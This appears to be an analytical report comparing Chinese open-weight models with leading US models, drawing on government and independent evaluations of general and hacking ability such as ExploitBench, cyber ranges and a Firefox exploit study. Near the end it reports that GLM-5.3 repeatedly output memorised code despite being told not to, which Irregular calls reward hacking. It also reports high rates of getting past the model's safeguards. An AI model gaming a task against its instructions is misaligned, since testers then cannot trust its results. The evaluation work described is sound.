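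CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind the leading models, two to five months more than DeepSeek's own estimate. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as putting V4 "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind. CAISI read DeepSeek's own figures as putting V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but DeepSeek did not claim parity.

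The DeepSeek scores that CAISI checked were accurate. The two organizations' overall assessments differed mainly because they reported different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, V4 Pro was within about a percentage point of Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's report did not include PortBench, where V4 Pro was 16 points behind, or ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where it was 17 points behind.

The obvious possible explanation is that DeepSeek trained on questions from GPQA-Diamond, which is public. It could not have trained on PortBench. Consistent with this, *How far behind are open models* estimates that open-weight models trail by eight to ten months on private benchmarks but only four to six on public ones. The paper suggests that developers of open models may fail to filter test questions out of their training data, train towards the tests, or both.

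CAISI's table gives two reasons for caution about the contamination explanation. CTF-Archive-Diamond is also public, yet V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 on it by 14 points. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, also has almost the same pattern of scores as V4 Pro, with 73 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified and 41 per cent on PortBench. Unless OpenAI's training data was similarly contaminated, PortBench is probably better at separating the strongest models from those a step below. Contamination may well explain part of V4 Pro's good showing on public tests, but it isn't possible to tell how much from these results.

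Held-out tests may also be biased. DeepSeek never sees the questions, but CAISI has to send them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. ARC-AGI-2 is only "semi-private", meaning that a few outside companies may have seen some of the tasks. *How far behind are open models* notes that any such exposure would help closed models and so exaggerate their lead over open ones. CAISI's results contain no evidence that it did.

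The same contrast appeared with GLM-5.2. CAISI agreed with Z.ai that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, far below even Opus 4.6, which is older than the Opus models Z.ai had compared it with.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That is a lag of six months, compared with eight for V4 Pro, but the scores don't really show that Chinese developers gained two months on the leaders. On the seven benchmarks outside hacking that CAISI ran on both models, the differences between GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are small enough to be due to chance. CAISI had also changed the tests. Its July report lists no results for ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weak points, and adds ExploitBench for hacking. These changes may explain the shorter lag as much as any improvement in the models does.

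### How far the lag depends on the tests

Other organisations estimate a shorter lag than CAISI does. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its own index and finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts V4 Pro 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. Estimates for V4 Pro therefore range from about two months to eight.

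Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, trace CAISI's large gap to three benchmarks: the hacking test CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI's weighting makes this plausible. If the equal weights cover only the nine benchmarks in the table, these three make up half of V4 Pro's overall score, because CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only benchmark in their subject area and PortBench is one of two in its own. The CTF-Archive-Diamond score is also partly an estimate, since CAISI ran only some of the tasks on V4 Pro and used the statistical model to fill in the rest.

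Brand and Lambert add that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. This probably matters less, because V4 Pro was not the only model affected. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each scored about six points lower with CAISI than on the official test, according to figures in the discussion under *How far behind are open models*.

Brand and Lambert also object more generally that CAISI's simple agent software understates what every model can do. Developers train their models to work inside purpose-built coding tools such as Claude Code, and people get much more out of them there. Brand and Lambert cite the use of AI to convert Bun, a large software project, from one programming language to another when benchmark results suggested that AI could not do such work. CAISI itself says that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts,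 agent software and budgets. It is much less clear whether better tools would widen or narrow the measured gap between open models and the leaders. Brand thinks open models are closer to the leaders than the tests suggest, while Lambert thinks they are further behind.

Analysts also disagree on whether the gap between open and closed models is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and then shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months.

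A gap measured in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at 8 points on its index, which it compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, yet Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months. Both figures can be right if progress came in jumps or sped up, but a reader who saw only one would get a different impression of the lag.

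*How far behind are open models* measures lag as the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024 and R1 passed them in January 2025, giving a lag of 4.3 months. This shows how old the closed models are that today's best open models can match. People planning defences usually want to know when open models will match today's best closed ones, which nobody can measure until it happens. If the gap is growing, the lag will underestimate that wait.

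### Objections to CAISI's comparisons

The 2025 report on DeepSeek drew the sharpest criticism, much of it about politics. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Axios reported in *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* that the report could help members of Congress who wanted to ban DeepSeek from government devices. One of them, Darin LaHood, said he hoped it would. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), Eric Hartford called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford has a stake in the matter too, because he makes AI models without the usual refusals.

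It is fair to criticize Lutnick's language, but it does not change the scores, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the public tests. Hartford's more specific complaints are about method, including that outsiders cannot reproduce results from secret benchmarks. That is true, and it results from keeping the questions out of training data. To reduce the problem, NIST suggests that testers release data on a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest private, or at least publish their settings and how they checked for cheating. CAISI publishes its settings in some detail, and in May 2026 it said it planned to release a full description of PortBench.

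Hartford also complains that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama or Mistral's. He overlooks gpt-oss, an open-weight model that was one of the four American models in the report. DeepSeek V3.1 beat it on SWE-Bench Verified, by 54.8 per cent to 42.6, and trailed it on the hacking tests. But a comparison with one open model is weak evidence of whether a weakness is particular to DeepSeek or common to open models.

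For V4 Pro, CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not drop tests on which a Chinese model did well. The set may still not have been balanced. CAISI was also less careful in presenting the results than in choosing the tests. Its chart compares scores on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks with scores on CAISI's, but from CAISI's set it includes only the benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged. The mathematics tests, on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6, appear in the table but not on CAISI's side of the chart.

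The finding on cost reversed within eight months. In 2025 the American model GPT-5-mini was cheaper than DeepSeek's V3.1. DeepSeek charged less per token, but V3.1 needed extra attempts that used up much of the saving, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains. In 2026 CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was neither significantly worse on public tests nor significantly more expensive per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent more.

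That range partly reflects how the two companies set their prices. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50. For input that the system had already processed, DeepSeek charged about a fifth of OpenAI's price. So tasks that involve a lot of new reading favour OpenAI's model, while tasks that involve a lot of writing or rereading favour DeepSeek's. A company that runs V4 Pro on its own machines pays neither price. CAISI published this result even though it favoured DeepSeek, which is evidence against the charge that it reaches the findings it is told to reach. The result also shows how quickly the 2025 conclusion, that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, went out of date.

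*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues against basing policy on how far foreign models lag behind American ones. A system that can run a hacking campaign on its own threatens American security whether or not an American system is better at it. CNAS argues that rankings encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks, and that governments should instead ask whether a model has crossed a specific threshold of danger.

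CAISI's scale seems to be of limited use for judging risk, because it has no point at which a model becomes dangerous, and a score of 800 means something only in relation to other models' scores. The lag, meaning how many months a model is behind the leading models, is more useful for planning because it gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have to prepare. But the lag in general ability can overstate that time. GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking.

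## Government tests of hacking skill

CAISI and UK AISI test hacking skill in two main ways, both simpler than a real break-in. In one, the tester gives the model a flaw in a single program, and the model has to turn it into a working attack, called an exploit. In the other, the model tries to carry out a complete attack on a simulated computer network, called a cyber range.

### From a flaw to an exploit

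Many older tests counted a crash as success, but a crash shows only that a flaw is real. Taking control of the program is much harder. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) therefore divides the work into 16 milestones, or flags, grouped in five tiers. The model attacks V8, a JavaScript engine whose sandbox is a walled-off area of memory meant to stop a fault from spreading to the rest of the program.

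| Tier | Flags | What the model has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Reach the faulty code |
| 4 | 3 | Trigger the fault |
| 3 | 4 | Control memory inside the sandbox |
| 2 | 5 | Get at memory outside the sandbox |
| 1 | 2 | Take control of the program, up to running code of its own |

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, compare the top tier to taking over an entire browser tab.

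The model has 300 turns for each flaw, and in each turn it can think and use one tool. It can submit any number of attempts. A grading program runs each attempt three times, rearranging the memory each time, and awards a flag only if the attempt works all three times. A model therefore can't earn credit by describing an attack or by copying a memory address from an earlier run. Lee and Brumley counted 429 submissions that tried to reuse a fixed address, and none earned credit that way.

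The final score is the share of flags captured across all 41 flaws. In the tier for finding the faulty code, the model can mostly rely on reading the patch it is given. Lee and Brumley treat that tier as a floor. Its two flags are worth 12.5 per cent, so a model can score that much without triggering any fault.

In May 2026, Lee and Brumley published results for nine models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not on public release, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight public models did so on any flaw in the standard setup. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 controlled memory inside the sandbox on three flaws, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so on none. Anthropic ran its own models for this study, though Lee and Brumley checked the results, and CAISI's later tests on ExploitBench also put Mythos Preview well ahead of the public models.

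### A simulated company network

UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold in the network, and its goal, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to steal data from a protected internal database.

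UK AISI usually gives each model ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and reports the average number of steps completed. Since most steps depend on earlier ones, the range tests planning and persistence as well as technical skill. When a model gets stuck, UK AISI cannot tell from the step count which of these the model lacked.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog summary of UK AISI's results. The next best model, Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16.

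### GLM-5.2 and its two scores

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 used two tests, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. The second draws on 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a purpose-built system to retrieve hidden text. The table shows the scores in per cent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
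| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 came last on both tests. GPT-5.5 was about level with Mythos Preview on the puzzles but 16 points behind it on ExploitBench, so the order of the leading models depends on the test. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about level with Opus 4.6 by combining these results with those from older hacking tests, using the same kind of statistical model as for general ability.

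The ExploitBench scores probably understate the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's score is 2.7 times as high. But if both models reached the faulty code nearly every time, as most models do, they each got 12.5 points for that step alone. Without those points, GLM-5.2 has about 9 points and Mythos Preview about 45, which is five times as many.

CAISI published the assessment on 17 July. Six days later, its joint report with UK AISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent on the same benchmark. Neither report explains the difference, but the most likely reason is that they counted flags differently. Lee and Brumley run each model three times per flaw, and their main score counts a flag if the model captures it in any of the three runs. The public leaderboard also gives an average across the runs, which Epoch AI shows on its chart.

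GLM-5.2 scored 21.0 per cent when Japan's AI Safety Institute gave it one attempt per flaw, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. That is close to CAISI's 21.4, which suggests that CAISI also averaged over single attempts. When CAISI later tested GLM-5.3, it took the best of three attempts, according to the same article. If the joint report's score for GLM-5.2 is also a best of three, a rise from 21 to 24 per cent is about what one would expect. Kimi K3's score in the joint report should therefore be compared with 24 per cent, not 21.

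Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives more exact figures from the joint report's charts: 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, published in August, has the same two numbers, which Z.ai probably copied from the agencies. If so, the match between Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 and CAISI's is no reason to trust the hacking scores that Z.ai measured itself.

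### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and with the leading American models, which they did not name.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the range | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
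| Complete solves of the range | Not given | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 captured about 5 of 16 flags per flaw, and the American models captured about 12. Kimi K3 was a clear improvement on GLM-5.2, but it never completed an exploit. The American average of 76 per cent comes from Shen, and GLM-5.2's zero comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Kimi K3 did better on the range, where it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The other nine must have averaged about 15 steps, so a typical attempt ended roughly halfway. That is close to the average for Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. Ten attempts are too few to show how often Kimi K3 would succeed, since one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The difference in average steps is better evidence that the American models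 were ahead.

ExploitBench was also the only benchmark behind UK AISI and CAISI's estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking skill. That estimate's wide margin of error doesn't account for how Kimi K3 would have done on a different kind of test. On CyberGym, where a model mainly has to reproduce a known flaw by making the program crash, Z.ai's card lists Kimi K3 at 80.0 per cent and Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8, so an estimate based only on CyberGym would have shown hardly any gap between the two.

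GLM-5.2 showed a similar contrast. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it on par with leading American models at investigating security problems and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Chinese open-weight models in mid-2026 seem to have been close to the leaders at finding and triggering flaws, but far behind at turning them into exploits. The agencies' overall estimate for Kimi K3 therefore probably exaggerates its lag in hacking as a whole. But the range result also put Kimi K3 well behind, and a flaw is of little use to an attacker who can't exploit it.

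### UK AISI's estimate of the lag

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

UK AISI made the estimate by matching each open-weight model to an older closed model that performed about equally well, then counting the months between their releases. Most of the evidence came from 70 short tasks in areas such as web security and cryptography. Eighteen need technical knowledge but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. UK AISI has 96 such tasks but used only 70 so that it could compare the results with those of older models. It got the same matches when it ran all 96 with a much larger token limit.

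On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both about four months older, at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make the lag five to eight months. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older.

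The upper limit of seven months leaves out V4-Pro's result on the range. V4-Pro did worse there than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even when new. By the same method, V4-Pro's lag on the range was more than seven months. UK AISI reasonably gives the ranges less weight because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. Still, "4 to 7 months" describes GLM-5.2 better than it describes open-weight models in general.

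It is also hard to check whether the gap narrowed. The earlier figure came from internal tests that UK AISI has not published in detail, and the new one depends on just two models. The narrowing may be real, but a different choice of models could have made it look larger or smaller.

UK AISI warned against using the estimate as a forecast. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched all came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that UK AISI had seen. Open-weight developers might have needed much longer to match those two models. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could.

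The lag also does not account for price. At the developers' advertised rates, a full attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. Many attempts with a weaker model may be as useful as one attempt with a stronger model, at least when failed attempts have no consequences.

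### Testing closed models without their filters

For these comparisons, CAISI and UK AISI used versions of the American models with the system-level safeguards switched off, so that a blocked task would not count as a lack of skill. The paper that introduced *ExploitGym* took the same approach. Because CAISI left the model-level safeguards active, refusals may still have lowered some scores slightly.

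The comparison with safeguards off is suited to estimating how long defenders have to prepare. Some defenders can use the strongest closed models without the usual restrictions. Baptista and Chen report, for example, that Anthropic gives vetted organisations access to Mythos, a version of Fable 5 without its hacking safeguards. The gap between closed and open-weight models in this comparison shows how far ahead these defenders are of anyone who relies on open weights.

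But the comparison is misleading about what an ordinary criminal can get. The version of GPT-5.5 that scored 40.7 per cent isn't available to the public, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run GLM-5.2, which scored 21.4 per cent. GLM-5.2 never refused an ExploitBench task when CAISI tested its safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint tests either.

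For someone without special access, an open-weight model could therefore be more useful than a closed model that scores twice as high. The difference depends on how easily people can get around the closed model's filters, which a capability score doesn't measure. Removing GLM-5.2's safeguards would probably add little to its ExploitBench score, since they didn't stop it from attempting the tasks.

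### From the simulation to a real network

After Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They also noted that the test is easier than a real network because it has no defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The test's designers also built in a path to the target.

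The lack of alarms matters most for a model that usually fails. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give it a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). On a monitored network, the first failure might alert someone who then closes the way in, preventing the other nine attempts. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* takes the success to mean that the model could finish the attack path under test conditions, not that it could reliably attack companies. That seems right, although the test range may be fairly realistic for the small companies that have nobody watching for alarms.

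ExploitBench also stops short of a real attack. The tester runs V8 by itself, without the further defences of a real browser. Lee and Brumley do not test whether an exploit would work on a slightly different version of the program or could carry a harmful payload past security software. The flaws are also public, so a model may have read about them in training. Lee and Brumley saw models recall general techniques rather than copy known exploits, but they don't claim to have ruled out copying.

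The tests may also make the models look weaker than they are in practice. In both tests the model works alone, but a human attacker could take over at the step where it gets stuck. The consulting firm Booz Allen argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing models in isolation substantially understates the risk, because attackers combine them with tools and other software. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument is sound. It applies especially to open-weight models, which an attacker can also retrain.

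A model may also stop before it has reached its limit. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), which tested open-weight models on ExploitBench, argues that an evaluation that ends at that point may miss some of the model's ability. CAISI partly addressed this with nudges, automatic messages that encourage a model to keep working. But in Lee and Brumley's tests, nudges raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 controlled memory inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, and cut the number for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8.

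Even the software that connects a model to the test can change the result. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose from 17.5 to 21.0 per cent when Japan's AI Safety Institute changed how its software handled the model's earlier reasoning. The institute warns that a model may have abilities it didn't show under one set of test conditions. Kimi K3's score of 0 out of 41 is good evidence that the model could not easily build a complete exploit by itself in July 2026, but much weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could do with its weights.

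## Five outside assessments of one model, GLM-5.3

Five outside evaluators published tests of GLM-5.3's hacking skill between 17 September and 30 October 2026. Two were government bodies, and the others were a rival developer, a non-profit and a security firm. They used different tests and had different interests in the result, so the findings they agree on are better established than those only one of them reported.

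### Z.ai's own figures

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the improvement to further training. The *GLM-5.3* card reports a score of 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2 and just ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 on 83.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 83.6. The score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* lists a score of 60 on the firm's index of overall ability, against a median of 35 for comparable models.

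The lead on CyberGym means little. Z.ai ran each of the 1,507 tasks once, so chance alone could move a score by almost two percentage points either way. The IT company noze (2026) adds that scores depend heavily on how much the tester tells the model about the bug it has to trigger. The benchmark has four levels of help, and OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 solved 3.45 per cent of the tasks at the lowest level and 17.12 per cent at the highest. Z.ai's card does not give the level, though earlier GLM models appear on the public leaderboard at the second-lowest.

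Z.ai itself reported that the leading American models were well ahead at building exploits. The card lists a score of 78.0 per cent on ExploitBench for Anthropic's model. eWeek attributes that score to Mythos 5, but the column heading on the card is "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", which suggests a system that passes some requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 seems more likely, because a fallback would probably have lowered the score on a test that consists entirely of writing attack code. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 105 of 869 tasks in two hours, compared with 181 for Anthropic's model and 216 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 25 more, while the American models completed 66 and 77 more.

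Outsiders can check very little of Z.ai's ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. When noze read it on 18 August, 53 of the findings were public and Z.ai was keeping the other 2,383 secret, which is normal while maintainers prepare fixes. News reports also differ on how serious the flaws are. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, while noze describes the same 1,097 as high or critical.

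It is also unclear how much of the work GLM-5.3 did. The ledger credits several organisations, although SC Media presents the flaws as the model's discoveries. The company Clouditera Security submitted 1,364 findings, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted 537 between them. These teams may well have used GLM-5.3, but noze concludes that the total describes a disclosure programme, not a model. Raw counts can also fall sharply when people check the findings. In a search by CyberGym's creators, AI agents produced 759 crashes, from which manual checking confirmed nine new flaws. The entries in Z.ai's ledger may already have passed such a check.

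### What each evaluator did

CAISI published first, on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that the model trailed leading American systems by around four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported on how well the model builds exploits and how strong its safeguards are.

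Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the main results of two studies. One, from 16 October, estimates the lag using Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index of hacking ability. The other, from 29 October, covers attacks on the Firefox browser.

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each, the model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry the attack through several dependent stages and recover when an approach failed. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench and published its results on 30 October.

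| Evaluator | Test | Result for GLM-5.3 | Comparison | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts | About 9.8 of 16 flags (61%) | Around 4 months behind leading US systems | Works for a government that wants American AI to lead |
| Anthropic | Building exploits | Working attacks in 12% of attempts | 14% for Mythos | Sells competing closed models |
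| Anthropic | Getting past safeguards | Succeeded 64% to 100% of the time | Same methods failed on safeguarded Claude models | As above |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ECI | Highest of any open-weight model | 6 to 7 months behind closed models | Non-profit with no competing model |
| Irregular | 13 multi-stage attacks | 3 completed at least once, no refusals | GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar test | Alarming results may bring a security firm business |
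| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench, one attempt | 8.34 of 16 flags (52%) | 33% for Opus 4.8, 21% for GLM-5.2 | Government institute with no competing model |

### Three scores on ExploitBench

Two outside tests roughly confirm Z.ai's ExploitBench score. Z.ai measured 54.4 per cent, Japan's institute measured 52.1 per cent, and CAISI measured about 61 per cent (about 9.8 flags out of 16, according to 日本時事新聞). The Japanese score is for single attempts, which tend to give lower results than the best-of-three counts that Z.ai and CAISI used. If Z.ai's score is wrong, it seems to be too low.

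Japan's institute nearly published the opposite result. In its first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 flags out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The testers checked the logs and found that the model had never submitted anything to the grading program on 32 of the 41 flaws, so it could not have earned credit for those flaws even if its exploits had worked. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4 per cent of its exchanges.

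The institute then changed three settings, mainly so that GLM-5.3 had access to its own earlier reasoning at each step. Submissions rose from 19 to 181, and the average rose to 8.34 flags. Because the institute made the changes together, it doesn't know which one mattered most.

They had good reason to look for a fault, because others had already reported that GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than its predecessor. Someone testing a less familiar model might have accepted 0.61 as an accurate measure of its skill. Evaluators who test models after release seem especially likely to make this kind of mistake.

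On 2 October the institute reported that the spread of advanced exploit-building to open-weight models was limited. It had based that judgement on GLM-5.2, although the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for five weeks. The institute corrected this in a second report within a month. GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on eight of the 41 flaws and ran its own code on seven of them. Opus 4.8 reached that tier once, and GLM-5.2 never did. The whole test cost about $679, or $17 per flaw.

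A model can capture a flag without using the intended flaw. Lee and Brumley checked for this in the models they tested, and noze reports that 36.4 to 83.1 per cent of captures used the intended flaw, depending on the model. In the other cases the model found a different way in. This hardly weakens the evidence of skill, but it matters to anyone using the results to decide which flaws to repair first, as the Japanese institute proposes.

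Z.ai, CAISI and Japan's institute all used ExploitBench, so their agreement shows that they measured the same thing correctly, but not that the benchmark resembles real attacks. Epoch AI's Firefox study is more useful for judging that. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update, and in the meantime an attacker can study a fix to learn what the flaw was. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The exploits would have needed only one click from the victim.

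### Close to Mythos, or seven months behind

CAISI, Epoch AI and Irregular each ranked GLM-5.3 above every other open-weight model they had tested. They all placed it behind the current leaders, as Z.ai did. The main disagreement is over how far behind it is.

The gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos looks small in Anthropic's comparison. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent. This was presumably Mythos Preview, the April 2026 model that Fasano and colleagues compare with GLM-5.3. The gap is also small on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 scored 52 per cent in Japan and CAISI measured 57 per cent for Mythos Preview in July. CAISI's figure, like the Japanese one, appears to be an average over single attempts.

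The two models' results differ more at the hardest step. Lee and Brumley found that Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws, compared with seven for GLM-5.3 in Japan. Mythos Preview had three attempts at each flaw and GLM-5.3 had one, which probably explains some, but perhaps not all, of the difference.

CAISI's figure of four months is consistent with Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 resembled Mythos Preview, because Anthropic announced that model in April, four months before GLM-5.3's release in August.

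Epoch AI's estimate is harder to reconcile with theirs. Six to seven months before August 2026 was January or February, the time of Opus 4.6, which was much weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview. The tests in Epoch AI's index may suit GLM-5.3 less well. The results of UK AISI's own tests of GLM-5.2 differed by about as much.

How an evaluator counts the months can also produce a gap like this, because hacking skill rose so sharply in April. Suppose the best closed model scored 40 in February, a new one scored 57 in April, and an open-weight model scores 52 in August. The lag is four months if counted from April, when a closed model first scored at least 52, and six if counted from February, when the newest closed model that the open-weight model can match came out. Both calculations are reasonable. The starting date matters too, since counting back six or seven months from mid-October, when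 Epoch AI published, leads to March or April.

Irregular's score of 3 of 13 measures whether GLM-5.3 could finish every stage of an attack. The other evaluators mostly tested whether it could attack a single program, and ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. Small differences in reliability at each stage grow quickly over a long attack. In a ten-stage attack, a model that gets through each stage 99 per cent of the time finishes about 90 per cent of its attempts, while one that gets through each stage 87 per cent of the time finishes about 25 per cent. So GLM-5.3 could be fairly close to the leaders at each stage and still complete far fewer attacks.

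GPT-6 Astra's 9 of 10 is too far above 3 of 13 to be due to chance, although the two sets of scenarios weren't identical and one may have been easier. GPT-6 Astra is also a much newer model to compare against than Mythos Preview. Irregular's account of the trend fits the other estimates better. Pogorelec reports that Irregular saw GLM-5.3 following a progression that began among closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months earlier, and continued with the models of 2026. That timing is consistent with either CAISI's estimate of the lag or Epoch AI's.

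"Completed at least once" is also a generous standard. It shows that GLM-5.3 can carry out an attack from start to finish, but not how often it would do so.

### Code recalled from memory

Irregular also had GLM-5.3 look for vulnerabilities deliberately planted in open-source code. A model may remember the original code from its training, in which case it can find the planted flaw by comparing the two versions. Irregular reviewed transcripts of the tests with the help of an AI agent. According to Pogorelec, code that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs examined.

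In some of those runs, the remembered code gave GLM-5.3 an early clue, and in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. The share of runs that would have failed without the remembered code could therefore be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent. If a model solved half the tasks in such a test, its score without any remembered code would be between 10 and 50 per cent, assuming the reviewed runs were typical. That range is too wide for the score to be much use as a measure of skill at finding flaws.

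GLM-5.3 broke no rule by using remembered code in those runs. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly told it not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so word for word and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting the desired result in a way the task forbids. A tester who looked only at the answers would have recorded these runs as successes.

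The violations also show that a tester can't remove contamination just by telling GLM-5.3 to ignore what it remembers. Cutting off internet access doesn't help either, because the code is already in the weights.

CyberGym is probably open to the same problem. Its bugs come from open-source projects and became public between 2017 and April 2025. Z.ai switched off the model's web tools, deleted the code's change history and blocked most websites. These are sensible precautions against looking up the answer, but they don't affect what GLM-5.3 learned in training. A model that remembers the repaired version of a program can work out where the bug was. Some of the 84.5 per cent may come from memory, and readers can't tell from the card how much.

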